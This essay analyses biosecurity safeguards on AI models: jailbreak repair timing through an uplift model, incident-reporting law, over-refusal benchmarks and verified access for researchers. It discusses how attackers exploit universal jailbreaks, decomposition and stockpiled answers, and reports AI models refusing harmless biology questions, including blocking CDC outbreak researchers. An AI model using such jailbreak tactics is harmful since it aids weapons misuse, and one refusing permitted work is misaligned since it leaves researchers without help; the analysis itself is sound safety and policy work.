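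Filtering training data could help with closed models too, by reducing what a jailbreak can extract before the provider patches it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) report that filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons preserved useful abilities and cut the margin by which a model beat guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. For example, with invented figures, if guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%. This reduction is modest, and a jailbreak would still reveal a good deal, but filtering, unlike a patch, is already in place when someone finds the jailbreak.

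## How fast a response has to be

A provider that takes ten days to fix a jailbreak can't tell whether that is fast enough without knowing what someone could do with the jailbreak in that time. Ten days is quick if the harm takes a year of questions to prepare, but too late if it takes an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with a method for calculating whether its response is fast enough. The method is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

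### The safety case and its one-month limit

The developer's model would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it is incapable of helping with biological misuse. The alternative is to argue that the safeguards hold up under attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), calls this a "red teamed" safety case.

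The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm of a certain kind above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold and the unit, such as deaths per year. Four supporting claims matter most:

- The assistant could only raise the risk that far by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The estimated risk is below the threshold, and would still be below it a month from now even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.
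- If the risk is heading over the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within a month.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

The developer keeps these claims true through the three policies described earlier. It tests before release, keeps red-teaming afterwards, and improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month if the risk is heading over the threshold.

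The developer's daily patches address jailbreaks that the classifiers caught or that people posted online or reported to the bounty programme. The month is for problems that these patches don't solve. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, a stand-in for a developer's cautious estimate of how long it will need, and recommend practising the response in drills before release.

The argument also requires the month to begin when the developer sees the risk rising towards the threshold, as it does in the summary. In the full version, the month begins when the developer finds the risk above the threshold, which would allow up to a month of excessive risk.

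### Turning effort into expected harm

Red-team tests can show how many hours it takes to get a given number of answers. Shah and colleagues write that more research is needed to relate this kind of difficulty to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues try to do so with what they call an uplift model, which has these terms:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
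| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| T | Time a person puts into an attempt, which varies from person to person with probability density f(t) | Expert judgement |
| p(t) | Chance of success for someone who puts in time t | Expert judgement and capability tests |
| Q | Dangerous requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them | Expert judgement and capability tests |
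| E(r) | Total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-team tests |

The success curve p(t) comes in three versions: p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post with the safeguarded assistant. In each situation,

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over people who persist for different lengths of time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant:

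U = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt − aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The paper's formula for the risk without AI uses p_pre instead of p_none. This must be a mistake, because Clymer and colleagues define p_none as the chance of success when nobody has deployed the assistant. As printed, the formula would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unsafeguarded one, so a safeguarded assistant could never appear to add risk.

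The red-team results enter through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Getting answers to r requests takes r/Q days without safeguards and E(r) days longer with them. Someone who obtains the same r answers has the same chance of success either way, so in this model safeguards reduce risk only because some people give up before they finish.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project needs 200 answers and a novice asks for 10 a day. The project takes 20 days without safeguards, and 60 if getting past the safeguards adds 40 days. If persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, the share of people who last at least t days is e^(−t/30). About 51% would last 20 days, but only 14% would last 60. A universal jailbreak that cuts the added time from 40 days to one raises the share who last long enough from 14% to 50%, which is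 almost as bad as having no safeguards.

To convert these shares into expected deaths, suppose there are ten attempts a year and a successful one kills 1,000 people. Because laboratory work usually fails, suppose too that a novice who finishes the project has a one in 100 chance of success, and a novice who gives up has none. Each additional percentage point in the share of novices who finish then adds one expected death a year (10 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). Suppose also that the project would take 90 days with books and a search engine.

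| Situation | Days needed | Share who last that long | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 | 5% | 5 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 51% | 51 | 46 |
| Safeguards working | 60 | 14% | 14 | 9 |
| Universal jailbreak available | 21 | 50% | 50 | 45 |

If the threshold is an uplift of 20 deaths a year, the developer can release the safeguarded assistant but can't leave a universal jailbreak unfixed indefinitely. The printed formula can't be right, because with the table's figures it gives the safeguarded assistant an uplift of 14 − 51 = −37, which would mean that releasing it saves 37 lives a year.

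Now suppose the provider closes the jailbreak. An attacker who started on the day it appeared can get all 200 answers if the repair takes 30 days, but at most 70 if it takes 7. The attacker can still use those 70 after the repair. If the 40 days of work that the safeguards add are spread evenly over the 200 answers, each answer takes 0.3 days with the safeguards working, so the other 130 take 39 days. The attacker then finishes on day 46, compared with day 60 if there had been no jailbreak.

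The next table repeats this calculation for other repair times. For simplicity, it ignores the one day the attacker spends on the jailbreak itself.

| Jailbreak closed after | Answers obtained by then | Day on which the attacker finishes | Share who last that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 58 | 14% |
| 7 days | 70 | 46 | 22% |
| 14 days | 140 | 32 | 34% |
| 30 days | 200 | 20 | 51% |

Until the attacker has all the answers, each day of delay in fixing the jailbreak brings the attacker's finish two days closer. To keep the uplift below 20 deaths a year even if every attempt began on the day a new jailbreak appeared, the provider would have to fix each jailbreak within about nine days. That assumption is pessimistic, because many attempts would begin when no universal jailbreak was available. But the nine days include the time before anyone reports the jailbreak, which was 20 days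 in the earlier example of response time. An attacker in that example could have collected the last of the 200 answers on the day the report arrived.

The result also depends on effort being spread evenly. If nearly all of the 40 days went into finding a universal jailbreak, a repair would force the attacker to spend another 40 days finding a new one. Any repair before day 20 would push the finish back to day 60. A repair causes this delay only if it blocks the whole family of jailbreaks.

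### The three-month simulation

Clymer and colleagues simulate many deployments to check whether one month is quick enough. In each one, novices begin attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The risk then climbs gradually and levels off at a higher rate. In their example, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so they conclude that a one-month limit is short enough. The delay arises because the jailbreak makes progress easier immediately, but an attempt still takes time to succeed.

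The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one month starts only when the developer notices the problem. The developer therefore has at most two months to notice it.

The last safe day for a repair comes before the day on which the risk crosses the threshold, because repairing the safeguards doesn't take back the answers people already have. If the provider closes the jailbreak on day 89, people who collected most of their answers while it was open can still finish over the following weeks, and the risk may cross the threshold anyway. The simulation shows what happens without a repair, so a developer would have to run it again with repairs on different days to find the latest acceptable repair date.

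One of the simulation's three assumptions is that once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves as if it had none. This is cautious but probably close to the truth, given the evidence that jailbroken models keep their capabilities.

It also assumes that a person's progress from then on depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using. In the worked example, someone who has spent 30 days against working safeguards has 100 answers, which would have taken ten days without safeguards. Once the jailbreak appears, this person continues as if on day 10 of the 20-day project and finishes ten days later. How soon a new jailbreak becomes dangerous depends on the people closest to finishing. Someone who already has 150 answers needs only five more days, so a repair that takes a week comes too late.

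The remaining assumption is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. This is the hardest to defend, because a jailbreak that spreads online could attract people who would never have tried, or bring back some who had given up. If it doubled the number of attempts, it would eventually double the risk. The provider would probably hear about such a jailbreak sooner, which would partly offset the increase.

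Clymer and colleagues treat the sudden failure of all safeguards as a worst case, but the AI Security Institute's results suggest that skilled testers can usually find a universal jailbreak. For novices, the three months should therefore start when a jailbreak reaches people who couldn't have developed it themselves. That date is even harder to establish than the date the jailbreak was discovered.

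### When a day is already too slow

Taking a month to respond is tolerable only if the attacker needs help for much longer than that. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave such cases to future work. At ten answers a day, an attacker who needs five answers has them in half a day. A provider that patches every 24 hours will usually be too late, so its safeguards have to stop the attacker at the first attempt. Some of the poison requests that people sent to ChatGPT were probably cases where a few answers would be enough. OpenAI's assumption that a biological attacker needs repeated help is plausible for a difficult laboratory project, but it needs testing for each route to harm.

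Attackers can also save answers for later. The uplift model assumes that a novice aims for a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from more. In the example safety case, experts put this number at three. Under this assumption, each novice gets only three useful answers from a jailbreak that the developer closes within 24 hours.

That limit describes how fast a novice can use answers, but an attacker might collect them much faster. In the worked example, suppose the novice can write down 120 of the 200 questions in advance and gets them all answered on the day the jailbreak works. The other 80 answers still take 16 days of effort against the safeguards, and using all 200 takes 20 days, so the project takes 36 days. About 30% of novices would keep going that long. One day of access would do more harm than the seven-day gap in the earlier table, where only 22% finished.

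In practice, novices can't save every answer in advance, because some questions arise only when an experiment goes wrong. A provider can also limit how many sensitive questions an account may ask in a day, and treat a sudden burst of them as a warning sign. With such a limit, the number of useful answers would again depend mainly on how long the jailbreak keeps working. The limit would also hinder honest biologists who need to ask many sensitive questions in a day.

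Providers never learn about some jailbreaks. Searching black markets and social media can turn up jailbreaks that are being sold or shared, but is much less likely to find one that a small group keeps to itself. Daily patching doesn't help with undiscovered jailbreaks either, because it needs an example to train on, and a decomposition attack may not provide one.

### Professionals and guessed numbers

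The safety case covers only novices, so it depends heavily on the claim that the assistant can't raise the risk above the threshold except by helping them. But Anthropic's five biology cases involved working scientists. Scientists may need fewer answers than novices, and an employer paying for a project won't abandon it because the software is frustrating to use.

The next table keeps the 200-answer project but varies how long people persist on average:

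| Mean persistence | Finish without safeguards | Finish with safeguards | Finish after a 7-day jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 26% | 2% | 5% |
| 30 days | 51% | 14% | 22% |
| 90 days | 80% | 51% | 60% |
| 300 days | 94% | 82% | 86% |

The safeguards prevent most attempts from finishing when people persist for 15 days on average, but they barely affect a group that persists for 300 days, however fast the repair. This is because a delay of 40 days deters only people who would give up within that time. To stop a professional group, a provider would have to make access much harder, or find the group and cut it off. In one of Anthropic's cases, account bans cut a group off only briefly.

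Novices may also be more persistent than the experts assume. The experts are only estimating how long a would-be attacker would keep trying, and there are few known attempts to check their estimates against. The other estimates are equally uncertain. In the worked example, tripling the deaths from a successful attack from 1,000 to 3,000 raises the uplift with working safeguards from about 9 to 26, so the developer could no longer release the assistant at all.

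Clymer and colleagues call the whole calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and recommend caution whenever the conclusion depends on its details. A developer can compensate for the uncertainty with pessimistic estimates, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

The model is more reliable for comparing repair times than for deciding whether a release is safe, because the number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk equally in every scenario and so cancel out in a comparison. If mean persistence is 30 days, attackers are about one and a half times as likely to finish when the jailbreak stays open for 14 days instead of 7. The comparison still depends on the estimate of persistence, but the developer has fewer estimates to defend.

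The same equations can also show the value of measures outside the AI company. Clymer and colleagues note that making society more resilient would lower the damage from a successful attempt, or the chance that an attempt succeeds. If vaccines and treatments halved the damage in the worked example, an open universal jailbreak would have an uplift of about 22 deaths a year instead of 45. That is still above the threshold of 20, but the provider would have more time to respond.

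### What the law requires, and when

The law also sets deadlines for AI companies, but lawmakers designed them to inform governments, not to limit how long a jailbreak stays open. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) places this duty in Article 55. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, specifies how many days they have to report.

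The American rules considered here are two state laws, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Does a jailbreak without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
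| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | Generally not, but it may require an updated risk report |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | No |
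| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | No |

The answers in the last column follow from the definitions. California and New York both define a critical safety incident to include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the trained parameters). The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is one in which a model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak does not fit this category because the user, rather than the model, gets around the controls.

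The catastrophic risk most relevant to biology is that a model gives expert-level help with a weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both laws exclude information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A universal jailbreak that reveals how to make a pathogen therefore isn't reportable until a disaster follows, and a single poisoning wouldn't count. The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't apply even if someone asked about a toxin and mentioned killing their parents.

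The EU code is broader because it covers even a single death and requires only a reasonable suspicion that the model led to it. It also recognises a "near miss", when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't trigger the deadlines in the table, but it can be a reason to update the report in which the provider explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. The provider has to complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" and share it within five business days of approving it. A jailbreak that gave weapon instructions to a stranger would arguably be a near miss, but it is less clear whether one that only a red-teamer used would be. The *EU AI Act* briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some leeway.

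New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to covering jailbreaks. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also required developers to report incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might have met that test. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026. The amended law has no such general category.

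Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and wanted companies to report only definite ones, but legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the duty to report incidents applies to all frontier model developers, regardless of revenue.

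For jailbreaks, though, the wider trigger would have helped more than the shorter deadline. In the worked example, a novice collects answers for 20 days and then has to do the laboratory work. None of these deadlines begins until people have been hurt and the provider has learned that its model was involved. A report within 72 hours could help the authorities respond and might stop a second attacker, but it would come too late to affect the first one's access.

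### A duty to report is not a duty to repair

None of the three sets of rules gives a deadline for closing a jailbreak. Under the EU code, a company that has reported a serious incident sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Resolving it means taking corrective measures to remedy the harm where possible and to reduce the risk. The code doesn't limit how long this may take, so a company could send its updates on time for a year while the jailbreak still worked. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that contains these rules, commits companies to reducing risks continuously, "including addressing serious incidents as appropriate", but "as appropriate" leaves the timing to the company.

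The state laws could make a response deadline binding indirectly. Both require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a company's framework promised to close universal biological jailbreaks within seven days, the promise would be legally enforceable. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to avoid such specific promises. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

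Companies could also set a response deadline under the EU code. A company that signs the code must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. One such condition could be that a universal biological jailbreak stays open longer than the limit derived from the company's own uplift model, about nine days in the worked example. The company would then have to reassess the AI model's risks, update its report and, if it found the risks unacceptable, strengthen its safeguards. The code doesn't require any company to choose this condition.

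## False blocks and verified access for researchers

A company that has promised to close a jailbreak within days will be tempted to block more than the jailbreak, because the quickest fix is to lower the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request. Suppose the company receives 100,000 legitimate biology questions and 100 attack messages a day (invented numbers). Lowering the threshold increases the number of attacks stopped from 90 to 97, but it also increases the number of legitimate questions blocked from 500 to 4,000. That is 500 more legitimate questions blocked for each additional attack stopped. This ratio tends to rise as the threshold falls, because the remaining attacks are those that look most like ordinary biology questions.

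According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users got a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

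In August Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. A provider can therefore reduce false blocks without raising the threshold again, but this took about two months, whereas lowering a threshold can take minutes. The 85% is also a relative figure, so it can't be used alone to work out how many harmless requests still fall back. Students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions get most of the benefit. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

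### What BioTIER found

SecureBio built a benchmark to measure both kinds of mistake, answering dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates and approved by consensus after three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Contents | Who should get an answer |
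|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

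Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. They used a majority vote of three small language models to decide whether each answer provided the requested content, not whether it was correct.

For ordinary users, a model should refuse the first two sets and answer the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the 398 prompts in the first two sets, at 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the 398 and answered nearly every harmless prompt. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, so over-refusal was largely limited to Anthropic's most heavily protected models.

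The harmless prompts that these models refused tended to be about subjects close to dangerous ones. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set are of this kind, so the test is deliberately hard. A student asking about photosynthesis would rarely be refused, even by Sonnet 4.6, but someone who teaches biosafety might be refused often. Anthropic's models also refused conceptual questions, not just practical ones, more often than other developers' models did.

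For the four models that refused the most dangerous prompts, a single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered. Marshall and colleagues do not name the theme, but most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Lowering the threshold for blocking is a poor remedy, because it would block many more harmless questions near the boundary before it caught a subject whose danger the safeguards barely detect. Training on the missing subject would probably help more and inconvenience honest users less.

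### The same model, a few weeks later

Marshall and colleagues first ran four of the leading models in May 2026 and repeated the test on 2 July with identical prompts and grading:

| Model | Refused of the 398 prompts, May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Scores on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Gemini's refusals had shifted almost entirely from the model to a filter in Google's API, which suggests that Google added a safeguard without changing the model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats the result as evidence that a provider can improve safety without refusing more harmless questions.

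That is true for the general public but not necessarily for virologists. The benchmark counts a refusal in the dual-use set as correct, although SecureBio wants verified researchers to get those answers. If Google's new filter blocks a vaccine researcher's question about a general laboratory method, Gemini's score goes up. A model that treated verified researchers as SecureBio recommends, refusing the whole first set and answering the whole dual-use set, would refuse only 63% of the 398 prompts (249 / 398). A provider would have to report the two sets separately to show how much a stricter filter hinders professionals.

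BioTIER also leaves out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English, so a high refusal score doesn't show that a model is hard to attack.

### Other ways to count the cost

Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, in *RefusalBench*, isolate the effect of risk by writing prompts in matched groups of three. The framing of the task stays the same, and only the risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use. A separate set of 15 clearly dangerous prompts shows whether a model refuses when it should. The main score is

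J = share of clearly dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that answers everything. On the public leaderboard for Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench*, nine models refuse at least 95% of the dangerous prompts, but they refuse anywhere from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the benign ones. Grok's J is therefore at least 0.92 and Kimi's at most 0.09, though a buyer who looked only at dangerous prompts would think the two about equally good.

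Kimi K2.6 behaved very differently on BioTIER, answering about 98% or more of the harmless prompts and refusing fewer than 30% of the risky ones. The two tests use different prompts, and how those prompts are framed may explain much of the gap. A model's false-block rate on a single test is therefore of little use unless the test resembles the work its users do.

Research also involves files and software, not just questions. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine analyses adapted from published papers and 46 fictional projects that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. LatchBio, a biology software company that took part, attributes this partly to safeguards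 that respond to the wording of a request in its summary, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. An agent may refuse a routine task because of a flagged word and miss a hazard inside a data file. If so, blocking more words after a jailbreak mainly hurts honest researchers, since anyone hiding a hazard will avoid those words.

The harm from false blocks can also be measured by the work left undone. On another LatchBio benchmark, of 111 biosecurity-related analyses, Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate at 50.3%. When refusals were counted as failures, Grok 4.6 led with 44.1%. A laboratory choosing a model would care about the second ranking, at least until its staff had a legitimate way past the refusals.

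### An outbreak, and two opposite policies

False blocks do the most harm when there is no time to appeal. Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation. The episode shows that safeguards can block people whose work is plainly in the public interest. The Next Web doesn't report which model the researchers used, how long the block lasted, whether it slowed the outbreak response or what Anthropic did about it, so the extent of the harm is unclear.

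Ordinary users had similar trouble. *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a May 2026 post by a user called pell, reports that Opus 4.7 paused a chat after a one-line question about developing a hantavirus vaccine. The notice included an option to continue with the older Sonnet 4 and said Anthropic was working to improve the filter. One user's post is weak evidence, but it fits Opus 4.7's BioTIER result, which was the second-worst on harmless prompts at 78.7%. In its August post about Fable 5, Anthropic describes a narrower classifier and promises trusted access, but doesn't mention the CDC.

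An advance arrangement with the AI provider is more useful to a public health agency than a better classifier. The provider already knows who the CDC is, for example, and could verify its staff and agree on a phone number for urgent problems before an outbreak begins.

OpenAI has leaned the other way, and its executives are reportedly reluctant to have ChatGPT refuse large numbers of biology questions. GPT-5.5's fall from 67.2% to 52.3% on BioTIER would fit such a policy, though we can't tell from the benchmark why the score fell. There is a decent argument for OpenAI's position, since nearly all the people asking are honest and an attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can try another model. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse.

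That argument is weaker for the best models. The benchmark doesn't check whether DeepSeek's answers were right, and an answer from an old open-weight model may be much less useful than one from GPT-6 Astra. But SecureBio puts the gap between open and closed models at only about four months, so a block on a closed model may delay misuse for less time than its provider hopes. A provider that blocks fewer requests also has to rely more on monitoring and bans, and the Journal's findings about ChatGPT suggest that OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 weren't adequate for that.

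### Why Anthropic wants to verify people

Anthropic's case for trusted access starts from research in which the same step is both useful and dangerous. Developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Chemists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to study such a component looks the same whether the scientist wants to make a drug or a poison.

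Sophisticated actors exploit the dual-use nature of biology to keep "plausible deniability", according to Anthropic's September misuse report, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*. In the five cases in the misuse report, the evidence that most worried Anthropic included a military institute and disguised locations, which a classifier could not have found in a scientific question.

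If a request doesn't reveal the user's intent, a better classifier can only identify dual-use work more accurately. The provider must still either block all of it and turn away drug developers, or allow all of it and occasionally help a weapons programme. Anthropic therefore wants to decide access based on who the user is, as GovAI also recommends for models that become more useful to science.

The first half of this argument is convincing. The second half assumes that vetting reveals what the classifier can't, which is less clear. A passport and a university email address show who someone is and where they work, but the people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists too, and some could presumably have produced genuine credentials. Verification does have two advantages. It attaches a name to the account, so a person who misuses it has something to lose, and it gives the provider someone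 to ask. The provider can call a vaccine laboratory about an odd series of questions and ask for its biosafety approval, which it can't do with an anonymous user.

### The schemes as they stand

All three leading Western developers now offer some form of trusted access in biology. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes the commitments to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

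| Company | Scheme | Who it is for | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trusted access, including the Rosalind Biodefense programme | Vetted users, among them the AI Biosecurity Lab | For the lab, OpenAI's most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology |
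| Google DeepMind | Trusted access programme | Vetted users; Google "will look to" include the lab | For the lab, the leading Gemini models and specialised science models |

Anthropic's one-sentence summary of its programme doesn't list Fable 5, the model whose biology block had frustrated researchers. According to R&D World's *Cradle’s CEO on the AI agent boom*, OpenAI has also trained a model specifically for biology and drug discovery, GPT-Rosalind, and released it as a research preview in April 2026.

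The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from 2026, says only that all three companies vet users for access to advanced capabilities and monitor account activity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building on the protocols that drug companies already use for dangerous biological material. This is sensible for a large drug company, which has a safety office and records of who may enter each laboratory. But those protocols control physical material inside a building, while an employee can use a chatbot at home to ask about something unrelated to the job. A provider would need to check the project as well as the employer, and to learn when someone changes jobs.

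The risk of verified access also depends on what verified users still can't get. Marshall and colleagues would have models keep refusing requests for the most dangerous material from nearly everyone, and would let a provider keep its restrictions on regulated pathogens even for verified researchers. A vetting mistake would then expose dual-use methods but not the most dangerous material. A scheme that switched off every biology safeguard for anyone with a university address would be much riskier, however carefully the provider checked the address.

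A provider that weakens its filters for verified researchers should keep fuller records in return, because it must rely more on later review when the filter no longer stops dual-use requests. It could reasonably store their biology conversations for a fixed period, restrict who may read them, and tell the customer when someone does.

### Who gets left out

Verification favours people backed by institutions. A university can supply a biosafety committee and a legal department to sign forms, but a three-person company or an independent researcher may have neither. Small laboratories could apply through a larger partner, though the partner would then have some control over their work. They can also use the weaker fallback model, which helps with routine tasks but leaves a company at a disadvantage against a competitor that has the stronger model.

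Researchers outside the United States also face the risk that a government will decide whether they get access. In June 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that the American directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In September AISI wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that letter and the later news that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If a government institute with longstanding agreements can be in doubt about its access, a university laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo has good reason not to start a five-year project that depends on such access.

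Trusted access is still worth offering despite this objection, because without it those laboratories would often be blocked along with everyone else. But the objection is a reason not to make vetted access the only route to useful biology. Improving the public classifier helps people who will never pass the vetting, and a provider will have less commercial reason to improve it once its largest customers have a working access scheme.

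### Borrowed accounts and insiders

Marshall and colleagues list problems that a verified-access scheme has to solve, including shared credentials, spoofing, uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent. They add that other fields check institutional affiliation, but nobody has yet systematically deployed such checks for AI biosecurity.

The risk of stolen or lent accounts grows with the number of users in the scheme. If one login in 1,000 is stolen or lent each year, a scheme with 2,000 users will have about two such accounts a year and one with 100,000 will have about 100. A provider can reduce that number by admitting fewer people, but this excludes more legitimate researchers. Requiring a physical security key would let the provider admit more people at the same risk, since a thief would need the key as well as the password.

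Resellers already sell access to ordinary accounts, and an account with weaker biology filters would be worth more to them. A group that keeps returning after bans, like the platform operator in Anthropic's first case, might find it easier to pay one verified scientist than to keep defeating the public classifier. But the scientist would be taking a personal risk, and a verified account that suddenly served a dozen unrelated projects would look odd given its stated purpose.

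An insider who uses their own account for a secret project is harder to catch, because the account, location and device are all correct and the provider expects dual-use questions from that account. The best evidence is probably a mismatch between the approved project and the questions, which the institution is better placed than the provider to notice. That doesn't help when the institution itself is running the secret project. For state laboratories, trusted access has to rest on a judgement about the government, which AI companies are not especially qualified to make.

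### Unpublished research

Scientists also have reasons not to share unpublished work with an AI company. A conversation about a new drug target may be very valuable to a competitor, and AI companies increasingly sell their own science products. Drug companies may therefore ask for zero data retention, which leaves reviewers without the text they would need, just when the provider has relaxed its filters.

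One compromise is for the customer to hold the records. The provider would keep only the classifier scores, and if these passed an agreed level, the customer's safety office would have to show the relevant conversations to a reviewer bound by confidentiality. This would protect trade secrets fairly well, but it would not suit customers the provider has doubts about, because a dishonest institution could alter or delete the records. A provider could offer the arrangement to established companies and keep its own logs of newer applicants' conversations, though this would again favour large organisations.

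### Whether restricted tools stay restricted

Managed access also covers specialised biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins or other molecules. Some developers publish a paper about such a tool but keep the code and trained model private, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) examined whether this restriction still works when an AI agent can write the missing code.

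*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that leading coding agents could reproduce selected functions of some tools from limited published information, but did not clearly reproduce the most complex tool tested. Some agents may have partly remembered published code, and the agents also received training data, which a developer can withhold. The result suggests that keeping code private may not be enough to restrict access to a tool, but it does not show that anyone can rebuild any restricted tool.

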